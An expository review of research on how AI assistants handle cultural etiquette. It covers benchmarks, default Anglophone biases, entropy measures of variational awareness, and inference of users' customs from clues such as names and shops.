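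An assistant cannot guess some facts. The email about the deadline addresses the supervisor by first name only, with a placeholder for the name. If a real user wrote "Dear Kenji", an assistant that knew the Japanese convention would still not know Kenji's surname or job title. It could leave a marked blank or ask. Asking is a good choice here because the question is short and the user can answer it or look up the answer.

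Adding etiquette can make a message worse for the sender. In the English email about the deadline, the delay comes from a dashboard that its owner has not updated. The Japanese version written under the prompt with explicit rules adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues count this as adaptation to Japanese custom, and a Japanese supervisor may well like it. But the employee didn't write that phrase, and if they can't read Japanese, they won't know they have accepted blame in front of their boss.

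### A country, a value or a rule

A user can answer a question about customs by naming a country ("She's Indian") or by stating the rule ("you shouldn't eat with your left hand there"). An earlier benchmark shows how much this difference in detail affected older models.

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Sarah eats dinner at a friend's home with her left hand. The model must classify the character's behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The stories don't mention the country, so the answer depends on what the prompt adds: the country alone, the country with a general value such as respect for traditional cleanliness, or the specific rule.

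The three best models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. Given only the country, they were right 51 to 56 percent of the time. Adding the value raised this to between 59 and 63 percent. Given the rule, GPT-4 reached 87.6 percent and Mistral 81.8 percent. Two people who judged 480 of the stories with the rule reached 95.6 percent. GPT-4 also helped write the stories, which may have favoured it.

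The improvement is unsurprising because the rule practically contains the answer. It suggests that asking "Where is she from?" would have helped these models much less than asking "Is there anything people avoid at the table?" But users who could answer the second question often wouldn't need the assistant's advice. That question suits someone who knows the custom and wants help with the wording.

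The models were also too ready to approve. Given only the country, the five best models on average accepted 75 percent of the acceptable behaviour but recognised only 43 percent of the violations. An assistant with that tendency would be a poor judge of whether a draft might offend someone. These models are now several generations old, so the figures may not describe current ones.

Models did worst on gifts in Rao and colleagues' benchmark, even when the prompt included the rule, but best on gifts in TaarofBench. The two benchmarks were probably testing different things. TaarofBench tested the Persian custom of refusing a gift at first. Gohari Sadr and colleagues point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette have similar customs, so the idea appears often in training data. Rao and colleagues' benchmark tested details such as the number, colour and presentation of gifts, which differ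 from country to country.

Cash gifts are even harder to get right. *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations about East and Southeast Asia, covers how much money to give on social occasions and what the giver can expect in return, as well as workplace hierarchy and business-card exchange. The right sum for a colleague's wedding may depend on how close the giver and the colleague are and what the colleague gave last time, details that no list of national customs will contain.

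### Writing the custom down before answering

When a model fails to use a public rule, a developer can supply the rule without asking the user. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. The first lists the customs that seem to apply to the request, and the second writes the answer from the request and this list.

On 483 questions from the SafeWorld benchmark, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, included at least one of the expected customs in 52.4 percent of its answers when working alone. When a specially trained 9-billion-parameter model wrote the list, the figure was 76.8 percent. It was 72.7 percent with a copy of that model without the special training, 74.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra and 84.3 percent with Claude Opus 5.5.

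The small model reached only 57.6 percent when asked to reason before answering. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a more knowledgeable model write the list, and less from the special training. Two people checked 50 of the questions, and their results support this. They credited 51 percent of the answers written without a list, 73 percent of those written with the trained model's list, and 75 percent of those written with a list from the untrained model, which had been shown three examples.

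The method raised SafeWorld scores for all fourteen open models that received the lists, and the smallest models generally gained the most. The largest assistants may not gain as much, since they already have more of this knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra only wrote lists in this study, so the results don't show how often either would choose the right form of address in its own messages.

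A list of customs can also lead a model to add things the user doesn't want. In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, someone asks about sunscreen and the list leads the model to add advice about local clothing. A resident may find this patronising, even if a visitor might welcome it. Even with the trained model's list, on average about half of the cultural points in the answers matched the benchmark's expected customs. Some of the others may have been valid customs that the benchmark left out, but the scoring could not show whether any of them suited the person asking. Zhang and colleagues recommend that applications let users explain their circumstances and dispute a custom. This matters most for local rules, because a model can describe what Japanese companies usually do but not what one department prefers.

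### Mistakes that only the recipient can recognise

A user who can't read the language of a message may check it by translating it back into English, but this does not help much with forms of address because English doesn't mark the same distinctions. The Bengali pronouns *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* all come back as "you", and a Japanese verb that is too casual for a supervisor comes back as the same English verb as the respectful one, so the translation looks right even when the message is too casual.

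*Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) found a related problem among people trying out the translation feature of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Many tested it on codes and symbols whose meaning they already knew, so they could tell whether it worked. With everyday languages they barely understood, users often could not judge whether a translation was accurate, let alone whether its wording suited the culture. Success with codes and symbols can therefore lead users to trust these other translations too much.

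People who know some of the language tend to judge a text by how smoothly it reads. Earlier studies discussed in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that readers use fluency to judge a translation's overall quality, and that clumsy wording reduces their trust more than a wrong meaning does. Current models rarely write clumsily. An email that addresses a Japanese supervisor by first name can be fluent, so a learner of Japanese may not notice the mistake.

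Even fluent writers let unsuitable drafts through. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (September 2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a supervisor in their own language. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct draft, and one with an indirect draft full of apologies. The drafts came from a pool written by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

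On average, more than 85 percent of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, whatever its style. Japanese participants who started from the direct draft used 3.7 fewer apologies, polite request forms and other softening expressions per 100 words than when they wrote alone. Americans who started from the apologetic draft used 4.9 more. Drafts in the style of the writer's own culture changed the rate by about 0.5 per 100 words or less.

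The experiment probably exaggerates how badly a typical draft fits. Sakai and colleagues chose the most contrasting drafts they could find and translated them so that both groups saw the same text. In ordinary use, a Japanese employee would write the request in Japanese, and the models produced more softening expressions when prompted in Japanese than in English. Participants also never sent the emails, and it is unclear whether they missed the mismatch or noticed it and didn't think it worth fixing. But they were native speakers writing to a boss they were told they had known for years, and they still left most of the draft alone, so someone writing in a foreign language is unlikely to edit more strictly.

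Sometimes the user is the recipient and still can't see the problem. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of an American who asks whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. A Japanese colleague who doubts it may reply with a phrase that literally means "It is possible." Translated literally, the reply sounds close to a yes. The American plans on having the report, learns at 5 p.m. that it isn't ready, and will more likely blame the colleague than the translation.

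Feedback from users won't reliably correct such errors, because the person who rates the answer is not the person it offends. *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of an email-writing tool, suggests having a model simulate how a reader from another culture might take a draft, so that the sender could change it before sending. The study doesn't test this idea, and the simulation would be less useful if the same model also wrote the draft. For example, a model that recommends accepting the taxi driver's offer is unlikely to flag that as a mistake when it plays the driver.

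## What models assume when no culture is named

An assistant can ask about a convention only if it recognises that the convention varies. If a model assumes that accepting a free taxi ride with thanks is polite everywhere, it has no reason to ask which country the ride is in.

Cultural knowledge is the ability to give the right answer for a culture that the request names. A model's default culture is the one whose conventions it follows when the request gives no clue about culture. A model has variational awareness if it recognizes that the right answer differs between cultures, whether or not it can give the right answer for each.

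A model can have cultural knowledge and still not use it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) describe asking GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered green. A model can also know that a convention varies without knowing the local version. It might have learned that Japanese departments differ in how they address supervisors but not what any one department does, and that would be enough to ask a good question.

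### The argument for meta-cultural competence

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that developers put too much effort into teaching models about particular cultures. They define a culture as any group that shares a way of life, whether based on region, religion, age, occupation or a mix of these, such as dog lovers from Albuquerque. There are far too many such groups for a model to learn in full, and their customs keep changing. Almost everyone belongs to at least one group that the training data covers badly.

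Saha and colleagues adapt a thought experiment by Bender and Koller about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. Two pairs of friends use the cable, and the octopus learns their habits well enough to cut it and reply in their place. Then a third pair arrives, whose shared past the octopus has never overheard. It could refuse to answer them, but that would shut out anyone unfamiliar. It could reply in the style of the earlier pairs, silently assuming that the same habits apply. It could go back to listening at fixed intervals, much as developers retrain models on new cultural data, but newcomers don't arrive on a schedule. Saha and colleagues prefer that the octopus detect the unfamiliar pattern, keep the conversation going and learn from it.

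They call this ability meta-cultural competence, a term from research on how people of different cultures talk to each other. The model needs variational awareness, and the system built around it has to tell the user what information is missing and get it with as few questions as possible. For the wedding invitation, the model would recognise that the request doesn't settle which word for "uncle" applies, and the system would tell the user this and ask which one to use.

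The researchers object to relying on knowledge alone because a high score on a cultural benchmark covers only the cultures in that benchmark. In *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, Saha adds that people don't know everything about all cultures either, yet they manage. The argument is most convincing for customs that only one family or office follows, because no amount of training data will include an uncle's childhood nickname.

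One objection is that adding more knowledge is the practical choice because developers already know how to do it. Saha and colleagues mention this view only briefly, in their limitations section, and call it short-sighted because adding knowledge won't scale.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. When the prompt named the country, the models' written advice matched the documented custom in 58 to 75 percent of cases. When the prompt also stated the custom, the figure was 93 to 96 percent. So if one of these models asked for the country and got a correct answer, its advice would still miss the custom at least a quarter of the time. Asking for the custom itself would help only if the user already knew it.

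Training on model answers raised these models' scores when they were given only the country. The gains were 5 to 12 percentage points on countries they had trained on, but every model stayed below 79 percent.

A model that relies on the user to describe a custom can be misled. When Arif and colleagues named the country but stated a false custom, only 16 to 43 percent of the advice matched the real one. The models often followed the false statement even when they had given the right advice from the country alone. When the prompt also expressed doubt about the custom, 43 to 91 percent of the advice matched the real custom, depending on the model. Further training made the models much better at rejecting false customs but somewhat worse at following true ones, so a model trained this way may contradict someone who is correctly describing their own community.

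How much knowledge is practical also depends on the product. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) recommends designing for a defined use and audience, which limits what a system has to know. A company that makes a tool for writing to Japanese clients can study those clients' customs in depth. The case for recognising variation is stronger for a general assistant, because its developer can't limit the audience this way. Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, note that the 2025 paper's recommendation doesn't specify which abilities researchers should measure now. They suggest testing separately what a model knows, how it presents that knowledge and whether it adapts during a conversation.

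### Measuring variational awareness

Saha and colleagues explain their measure using the side of the road people drive on, which is the right in about two-thirds of countries and the left in the rest. If a user asks, "Which side do people keep when driving?", an assistant that answers "the right" is wrong for about a third of countries. "Most on the right, some on the left" is a better answer, but a model might just as easily say "most on the left, some on the right." The researchers therefore use the probability that the model gives each answer instead of relying on its wording.

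They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has zero. With no country named, the entropy of the driving question is

$$-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\approx 0.39+0.53=0.92 \text{ bits.}$$

Once the user names Kenya, where people drive on the left, only one answer is possible and the entropy falls to zero. (The 0.92 figure counts every country equally. For an assistant with mostly American users, the uncertainty about what a user needs would be lower.)

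A model with variational awareness should likewise be uncertain when the prompt names no country and much less uncertain when it does. Saha and colleagues don't require the model's entropy to match the true figure, since that would test whether it knows every country's rule. They check only that entropy moves in the right direction. Their full measure covers every possible group of countries, and a simplified version gives the average drop in entropy when the prompt supplies a single country:

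$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left[\hat H(\text{no country})-\hat H(c)\right]$$

Here *C* is the set of countries, and *Ĥ* is the entropy of the model's answers, first with no country in the prompt and then with country *c*.

A model might give "right" a probability of 70 percent when the prompt names no country and "left" 95 percent when it names Kenya. Its entropy would then fall from 0.88 to 0.29 bits, a drop of 0.59. The drop would be the same if the model wrongly gave "right" 95 percent for Kenya. A second model might give "right" 95 percent with no country and "left" 95 percent for Kenya. Its answer for Kenya would be correct, but its drop would be zero because its entropy is 0.29 bits in both cases.

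The measure doesn't completely separate awareness from knowledge. A model that has learned that driving sides vary, but not which side Kenya uses, would be uncertain whether or not the country was named. Its drop in uncertainty would be close to zero, even though it recognises the variation and could usefully mention it.

Etiquette is also less clear-cut than driving, because naming the country rarely settles the question. After the user says "Japan", the assistant still has to choose between a job title and *-san*. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that people agree least when they judge situations from their own country, and that models can pick the majority's answer without matching how divided people are. A model that became certain once the country was named would therefore be overconfident about many customs.

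### A small test on Llama

Saha and colleagues tried the simplified measure on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. They took 25 factual questions about everyday topics such as driving and food from an existing dataset with answers for five countries. They asked each question once without naming a country and once for each of the five, and recorded the probability the model gave each answer option.

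| | China | India | Iran | Kenya | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in entropy | −0.023 | −0.049 | −0.293 | −0.114 | 0.094 |
| Questions where entropy fell | 40% | 48% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Correct answers | 44% | 44% | 44% | 48% | 36% |

A negative number means the model became less certain on average when the prompt named the country. The average was negative for Iran, less so for Kenya, and positive only for the United States. Yet the model was most accurate on Kenya and least accurate on the United States, which fits the claim that knowledge and variational awareness are different.

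The differences between most of the countries may be noise. With only 25 questions, and results that varied widely between them, the averages for China, India, Kenya and the United States are all close enough to zero that they could be due to chance. Iran's average is less likely to be due to chance, but it could mean either that the model was overconfident when no country was named or that it was uncertain about Iran.

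The method also assumes that the model's next word will be its answer, and the probabilities partly reflect how common each word is in the training data. Saha and colleagues present the test only as an illustration. Other researchers could not easily repeat it on models whose developers keep these probabilities private. The test covers facts, so it can't show whether a model recognises that forms of address vary.

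### Default etiquette

The most direct evidence on default manners comes from Arif and colleagues, who also tested models without naming a country. They took customs from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide, and used another model to turn each one into a situation. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. In Indonesia, according to the guide, the host should put it aside to open later. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B wrote advice for each situation, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the custom. Human annotators agreed with each judge on about 86 percent of a small sample.

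When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country narrowed the gap to between 7 and 9 points, mostly by improving the advice for the other countries.

The researchers also compared the models' internal states with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed those states least. In effect, the models treated a prompt with no country much like one about the United States.

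Multiple-choice tests can hide this default. When no country was named, the models picked the documented behaviour from two options in 70 to 78 percent of cases, but their written advice matched it in only 40 to 52 percent. Users mostly ask for written advice, so the lower figures are closer to what they would get.

All the prompts were in English. Someone who writes in English and mentions no country may well live in an English-speaking one, so following Anglophone customs is partly a sensible guess. But that guess is wrong for users writing about a relative or colleague elsewhere. The three models are fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently.

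### Defaults in other languages

If the default were only a guess from the language, it should disappear when the user writes in another language. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" The questions were put to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in twelve languages.

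In the eleven languages other than English, 50 percent of responses included the American answer. Countries often share a rule, so some overlap is natural, but that would account for only 26 percent. In a typical error, a model answered a French question about when "the constitution" was signed with the date of the American one.

Such complete replacements made up 6.5 percent of responses. In another 17.5 percent, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. When a user asked in Korean for their international phone code, for example, the response listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan, with a note that the code depends on location. Mor-Lan and colleagues count this as American bias, and the choice of extra countries does suggest it. But the response also reflects that codes vary by location and includes the one a user in Korea needs. The 50 percent figure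 therefore overstates how often people get the wrong country's answer.

When several countries share a language, models favour the more populous ones, so the default isn't always American. A Spanish speaker from Honduras or Bolivia is less likely to get a local answer than one from Mexico. The study's questions cover laws, dates and phone numbers, where a user can check the answer. It didn't test etiquette, where defaults could follow the same pattern.

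A model's apparent default culture can also depend on how researchers test for it. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that models default overwhelmingly to Anglophone cultures. *CulTrace* (2025) examined models' internal processing to see which culture they wrongly drew on when answering questions about others. It was Japan for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the United States for a small Gemma model. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found that without clues several models leaned toward guessing that a user was American, yet models mostly answered in metric units. It is safer to describe a model's default on a particular matter than to assume that one country explains all its behaviour.

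### Why value surveys are weak evidence about manners

Other studies give models questionnaires about values. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They compared each model with each of six countries by adding up the differences between their scores, so a smaller total means a closer match.

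With no culture named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Their distances from it were 52 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 87 for GPT-5, 97 for DeepSeek-V3, 108 for GPT-4.1 and 114 for Claude Opus 4. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, at 68 and 89, and Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six cultures.

A companion study, Luther and Brown's *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), compared GPT and DeepSeek models with the United States and China only. GPT-5 and both DeepSeek models were again close to the United States when prompted in English. Although DeepSeek is a Chinese company, its models stayed closer to the United States than to China even when the researchers prompted them in Chinese and told them to answer as Chinese people would.

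"Closest to the United States" means closest among the few countries tested, and Canada or Australia might have been closer. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models share a default set of values that doesn't belong to any nation. The distances also vary between studies. DeepSeek-V3 was 97 points from the United States in one of Luther and Brown's studies and 68.5 in the other, although both tested it in English with no culture named. Both studies centre the scales on the range of the models' own answers, so a model's distance depends partly on which other models were tested.

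In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that reversing the order of answer options in a questionnaire, or switching between numbers and full text, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between national populations. They also found that how well a model matches a culture on one or two of Hofstede's dimensions barely predicts how well it matches on the others.

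Even a reliable survey would reveal little about a model's grasp of etiquette. Hofstede's questions include how important free time is and whether an employee may break a company rule for the company's benefit. Someone could answer both as most Americans do and still know how to decline a Japanese supervisor's invitation. The survey places the largest Llama 3.1 model near Iran, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B usually got taarof wrong. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't rule out a connection between survey answers and knowledge of etiquette, but the survey result isn't enough to show that Llama would know to refuse the free taxi ride. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, notes that the values models report in questionnaires often differ from those they show in open-ended conversation.

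### Metaphors with and without a country

Free writing avoids some of the problems of questionnaires. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had a Gemini 3 Flash model write 600 metaphors for time, death, success, family and freedom. Some prompts named the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, and others named no culture. The researchers then measured how similar in meaning the metaphors were.

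Metaphors for time written when no culture was named were closer to the American metaphors than to the Indian or Brazilian ones, and those for death were closer to the American metaphors than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. Metaphors for family showed no significant lean. Those for success were closer to the Japanese metaphors than to the American ones. Those for freedom were closer to the American metaphors than to the Indian ones, but closer still to the Brazilian ones.

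The results for time and death are fairly strong, but those for success and freedom only just reached statistical significance, and one or two of the twenty comparisons could have reached it by chance. The study used one model and English text only. It still suggests that a model can lean toward the United States on one subject and not on another, so a developer who checks a model's default on a few topics can't assume the rest will match.

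Naming the culture also led to repetitive, stereotyped responses. When the prompt asked for an Indian metaphor for death, 17 of the 20 responses described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky. When it asked for a Chinese one, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Veselovsky and colleagues found that short stories also became more alike and more stereotyped when the prompt stated where the user lived. An assistant that asks which country a wedding guest comes from may choose a better greeting but fill the rest of the invitation with clichés about that country.

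## Inferring a person's customs from clues

An assistant that can work out a custom from the conversation spares the user a question. If someone mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French retail chain, the assistant can give temperatures in Celsius without asking. The inference takes three steps, each of which can fail: from the clue to a background (a Fnac customer probably lives in France), from the background to a custom (people in France use Celsius), and from the custom to what this person wants. The last step may fail for an American who moved to Paris last month and still thinks in Fahrenheit.

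Errors build up along the way. If each step were right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The assistant can also be right by luck, because different backgrounds often share a custom. Miao and colleagues give a formula that takes this into account:

$$P(y\mid X)=\sum_{B}P(y\mid X,B)\,P(B\mid X)$$

Here *X* is the conversation so far, *B* is a possible background and *y* is a possible answer. The formula weights the answer for each background by how likely that background is. If the conversation suggests a 50 percent chance that the user is French, 30 percent that they are Japanese and 20 percent that they are American, Celsius has an 80 percent chance of being right, because France and Japan both use it. A price in euros has only a 50 percent chance. The assistant can therefore assume a temperature unit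 more safely than a currency, even though it knows equally little about the user in both cases.

Knowing a user's cultural background for certain doesn't help with some requests. An assistant could be sure that a user's family comes from Delhi and still not know whether the uncle on the guest list is a *tau* (father's older brother), a *chacha* (father's younger brother) or a *mama* (mother's brother).

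### From clue to background

A name is often the earliest clue an assistant has. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis in which the user's name was the most common item in ChatGPT's stored memories. The researchers took the 30 most popular first names from each of 30 countries and put "My name is" and one of these names before questions about food, clothing, traditions and rituals. Another model judged whether each reply leaned toward a particular country, and its judgments matched human labels on 95 percent of a sample of 300. The researchers then subtracted any lean the tested model showed without a name.

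Korean and Russian names had some of the strongest effects, raising the share of Llama 3's replies that leaned toward the matching country by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect, and with some models they produced fewer suggestions from the matching country than no name did. The wording of the question also mattered. Replies to questions containing the word "tradition" leaned very little toward the matching country until a name was added, and then leaned heavily.

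Many names are used in several countries, and the models usually favoured one of them. For the name James, they leaned toward the United States by 12 percent, the United Kingdom by 6 percent and Canada by 0.6 percent. Population justifies only part of this difference, since the United States has about nine times as many people as Canada but the lean toward it was about twenty times as strong.

A name can also be a poor guide to how someone lives. Pawar and colleagues mention migrants, diaspora communities and multicultural families. Someone with a Korean name may have grown up in São Paulo, and the daughter of a Russian mother and an Egyptian father may follow the customs of either family, both or neither. Conversely, some immigrants adopt a common Western name but keep their customs. In person, people usually have other cues that correct a first impression, but an assistant may have only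 the name. The study had no real users, so it shows how strongly models act on names but not how often they are wrong. Pawar and colleagues recommend that models be open about such assumptions so that users can correct them.

Food and hobbies can affect a model in the same way. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated 14,000 conversations in which users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some conversations included only topics that people stereotypically associate with a particular group. For example, a user might say that miso soup is their favourite food and ask what else to try. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the user's presumed age, gender, race or social class from the model's internal state.

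The classifier read "Asian" from Gemma 2 9B 7.4 percent of the time after neutral conversations and 98.8 percent of the time after conversations full of stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. Such topics are weak evidence that a user is Asian, since many people who like miso soup, for example, have no Asian relatives.

Users can't reliably discover these assumptions by asking. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of replies. But when a user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

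Stereotypes sometimes outweighed even what users had said explicitly about themselves. When users introduced themselves as white and then mentioned interests associated with another group, the classifier read the stereotyped group from Gemma's internal states more often than the stated one. Llama's internal states matched users' statements much more reliably, except about gender. These are small models from 2024, and their internal states affected their visible answers less than one might expect from the classifier's results. Still, an assistant that loses track of what a user has said about themselves could choose the wrong customs.

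Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by adjusting the model's internal state toward the identity the user had stated. When the user had stated nothing, adjusting it toward "no information" did not work, and answers mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. It may be easier to make a model use what a user has said than to stop it from inferring what the user has left out.

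### From background to custom

Miao and colleagues built CAPRI, a test that measures separately whether a chatbot recognises a user's background and whether it acts on it. It has 4,992 short conversations between a chatbot and users from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each ends with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. Most questions concern temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, where the right unit depends on the country. The researchers used pictures because a written description might have revealed the unit.

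Every conversation comes in six versions, shown here for a French user:

1. The final question alone.
2. A full conversation with neutral wording in place of every clue, such as "an online platform" for the shop.
3. A conversation that stops after one clue, such as a purchase from Fnac.
4. A conversation that stops after a second clue, such as a phone number in the French format.
5. The full conversation with both clues.
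6. The neutral conversation with "I am from France" added.

The researchers tested models from the Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. When asked where the user was from, the best model in each family almost never named the right country without a clue, but did so about 80 percent of the time with one clue and nearly always with two. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly. It was right 30 to 60 percent of the time without any clue, because metric units are often correct anyway, and it was still less accurate than their country naming after two clues. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every family except Llama.

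The models could work out the country and knew its units, but they often didn't combine the two. Letting them reason before answering helped, but telling them to work out the user's background first helped more. It made their accuracy on units at least as high as their accuracy on countries, except in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models. For the larger models, a developer could fix much of the problem with this instruction, and the model wouldn't need to ask the user an extra question.

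The 80 percent figure measures how well models interpret clues, not how well the clues describe people. CAPRI counts a user as French if the clues point to France, so it would count the American in Paris who shops at Fnac as French. It also uses clues chosen to be distinctive, while real conversations often contain vaguer ones.

People don't do this perfectly either. Miao and colleagues recruited people who had lived in the relevant country for at least five years and had them play the chatbot. The participants gave a suitable unit in 91 percent of conversations about that country. When the researchers mixed in conversations with American users, the same participants were right only 75 percent of the time. A warm-up exercise had reminded them of the other country, and some probably kept answering with it in mind.

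When asked for the user's country without any clue, the models most often answered "unknown", which is correct. How often they guessed the United States varied even within one family. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model guessed it 94 percent of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter version declined to guess. The models' choice of units didn't follow from these guesses, since they mostly used metric units but gave prices in dollars. Asking a model where it thinks the user lives is therefore a poor way to predict which convention it will follow.

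Even a custom as simple as which units people use varies within a country. British people use Celsius for temperature and miles per hour for speed. They mix systems for distance and room size, so Miao and colleagues left both out for British users. Some participants gave room sizes in *jō*, a Japanese unit, or *pyeong*, a Korean one, but the researchers saw neither in the models' answers.

CAPRI also includes questions with no single right answer, such as whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening. For these, Miao and colleagues counted how often the answer changed. Three of the models changed 3 to 9 percent of their answers on average when told the user's country, but the count doesn't show whether the new answers suited the users better.

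Etiquette is harder to get right than units. Arif and colleagues found success rates of 58 to 75 percent when the country was named. If a model had to infer the country from one clue and was right 80 percent of the time, those rates would fall to about 46 to 60 percent. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and a model that inferred the wrong country could still give suitable advice by chance.

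A clue about what people care about can be as useful as one about where they live. Arif and colleagues gave models a general value for each of 3,495 of their situations. In one, a colleague in Thailand has presented a project plan with several errors. The value is that avoiding offence to others is important, and the custom is to point out the errors indirectly. Across these situations, the models' advice matched the custom in 63 to 77 percent of cases when they had only the country, 61 to 75 percent when they had only the value, and 76 to 89 percent when they had both. A user who mentions that nobody on the team likes to embarrass anyone has therefore helped the assistant, even if they never name the country.

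### Customs that show in earlier conversations

Users sometimes reveal a custom by how they talk or what they say about their lives, so the assistant doesn't have to guess it from their country. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such clues when they give health advice. The study created 60 fictional users, ten for each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). Each user had 18 earlier conversations with an assistant and then asked 52 questions from real health forums.

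None of the users said where they were from, but a user might greet the model with "Namaste" or mention leaving decisions to older relatives. The researchers assigned each user's values at random, so two Nepali users could differ on the same custom. A model that recognised the culture and assumed the user followed all its customs would often be wrong.

The table gives GPT-5.2's results. The middle column covers customs a user followed, and the last covers customs a user preferred to avoid.

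| What GPT-5.2 had to go on | Advice fitted a custom the user followed | Advice fitted the user's wish to avoid a custom |
|---|---|---|
| The health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural clues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A list of the user's customs | 22.2% | 50.9% |

GPT-5.2 earned most of its higher score in the last column without reading anything about the user. General health advice leaves out most Afghan or Nepali customs, so it suits someone who wants to avoid them. The middle column is a better test of inference, and GPT-5.2 scored only three percentage points higher there when given the earlier conversations. It still scored below 25 percent when given a complete list of the user's customs, so poor inference explains only part of the failure.

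The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they are. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist from each user's customs and then marked the advice against it. Its marks agreed with two human annotators' only 62 and 64 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74 percent of the time. A sensible answer about a rash may also not need to mention that the user defers to older relatives. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

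### From custom to what this person wants

An assistant can identify someone's background correctly, know the usual custom and still give that person the wrong answer. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities. They had seven models predict how each of 1,000 respondents answered 55 questions, once with no information about the person and once with a profile listing details such as age, education, occupation and continent.

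The profile improved average accuracy for five of the seven models. Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and real answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Llama-3.1-70B improved most, from 0.34 to 0.61, while GPT-5.1 rose only from 0.58 to 0.61.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how far the predictions drifted toward the average member of the person's group. They calculated the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers were:

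$$\text{Rate}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\lVert m_u-c_g\rVert<\lVert h_u-c_g\rVert\,\big]$$

*U* is the set of people, *m* is the model's answers, *h* is the person's own answers and *c* is the group's median answers. The term in brackets is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose a group's median answer on a ten-point question is 7 and one member answers 3. If the model predicts 6 for that member, its prediction is one point from the median while the member's own answer is four points away, so the prediction on that question is shifted toward the group.

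When given a profile, GPT-5.1 placed 80.8 percent of people closer to the centre of their group than they really were. The human baseline is about 50 percent, because a randomly chosen member of the same group is closer to the centre about half the time. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern stereotyping. To check that it depended on the groups in the profile, they shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. For GPT-5.1 and four other models, the pull toward people's real groups was stronger than chance for all six characteristics tested.

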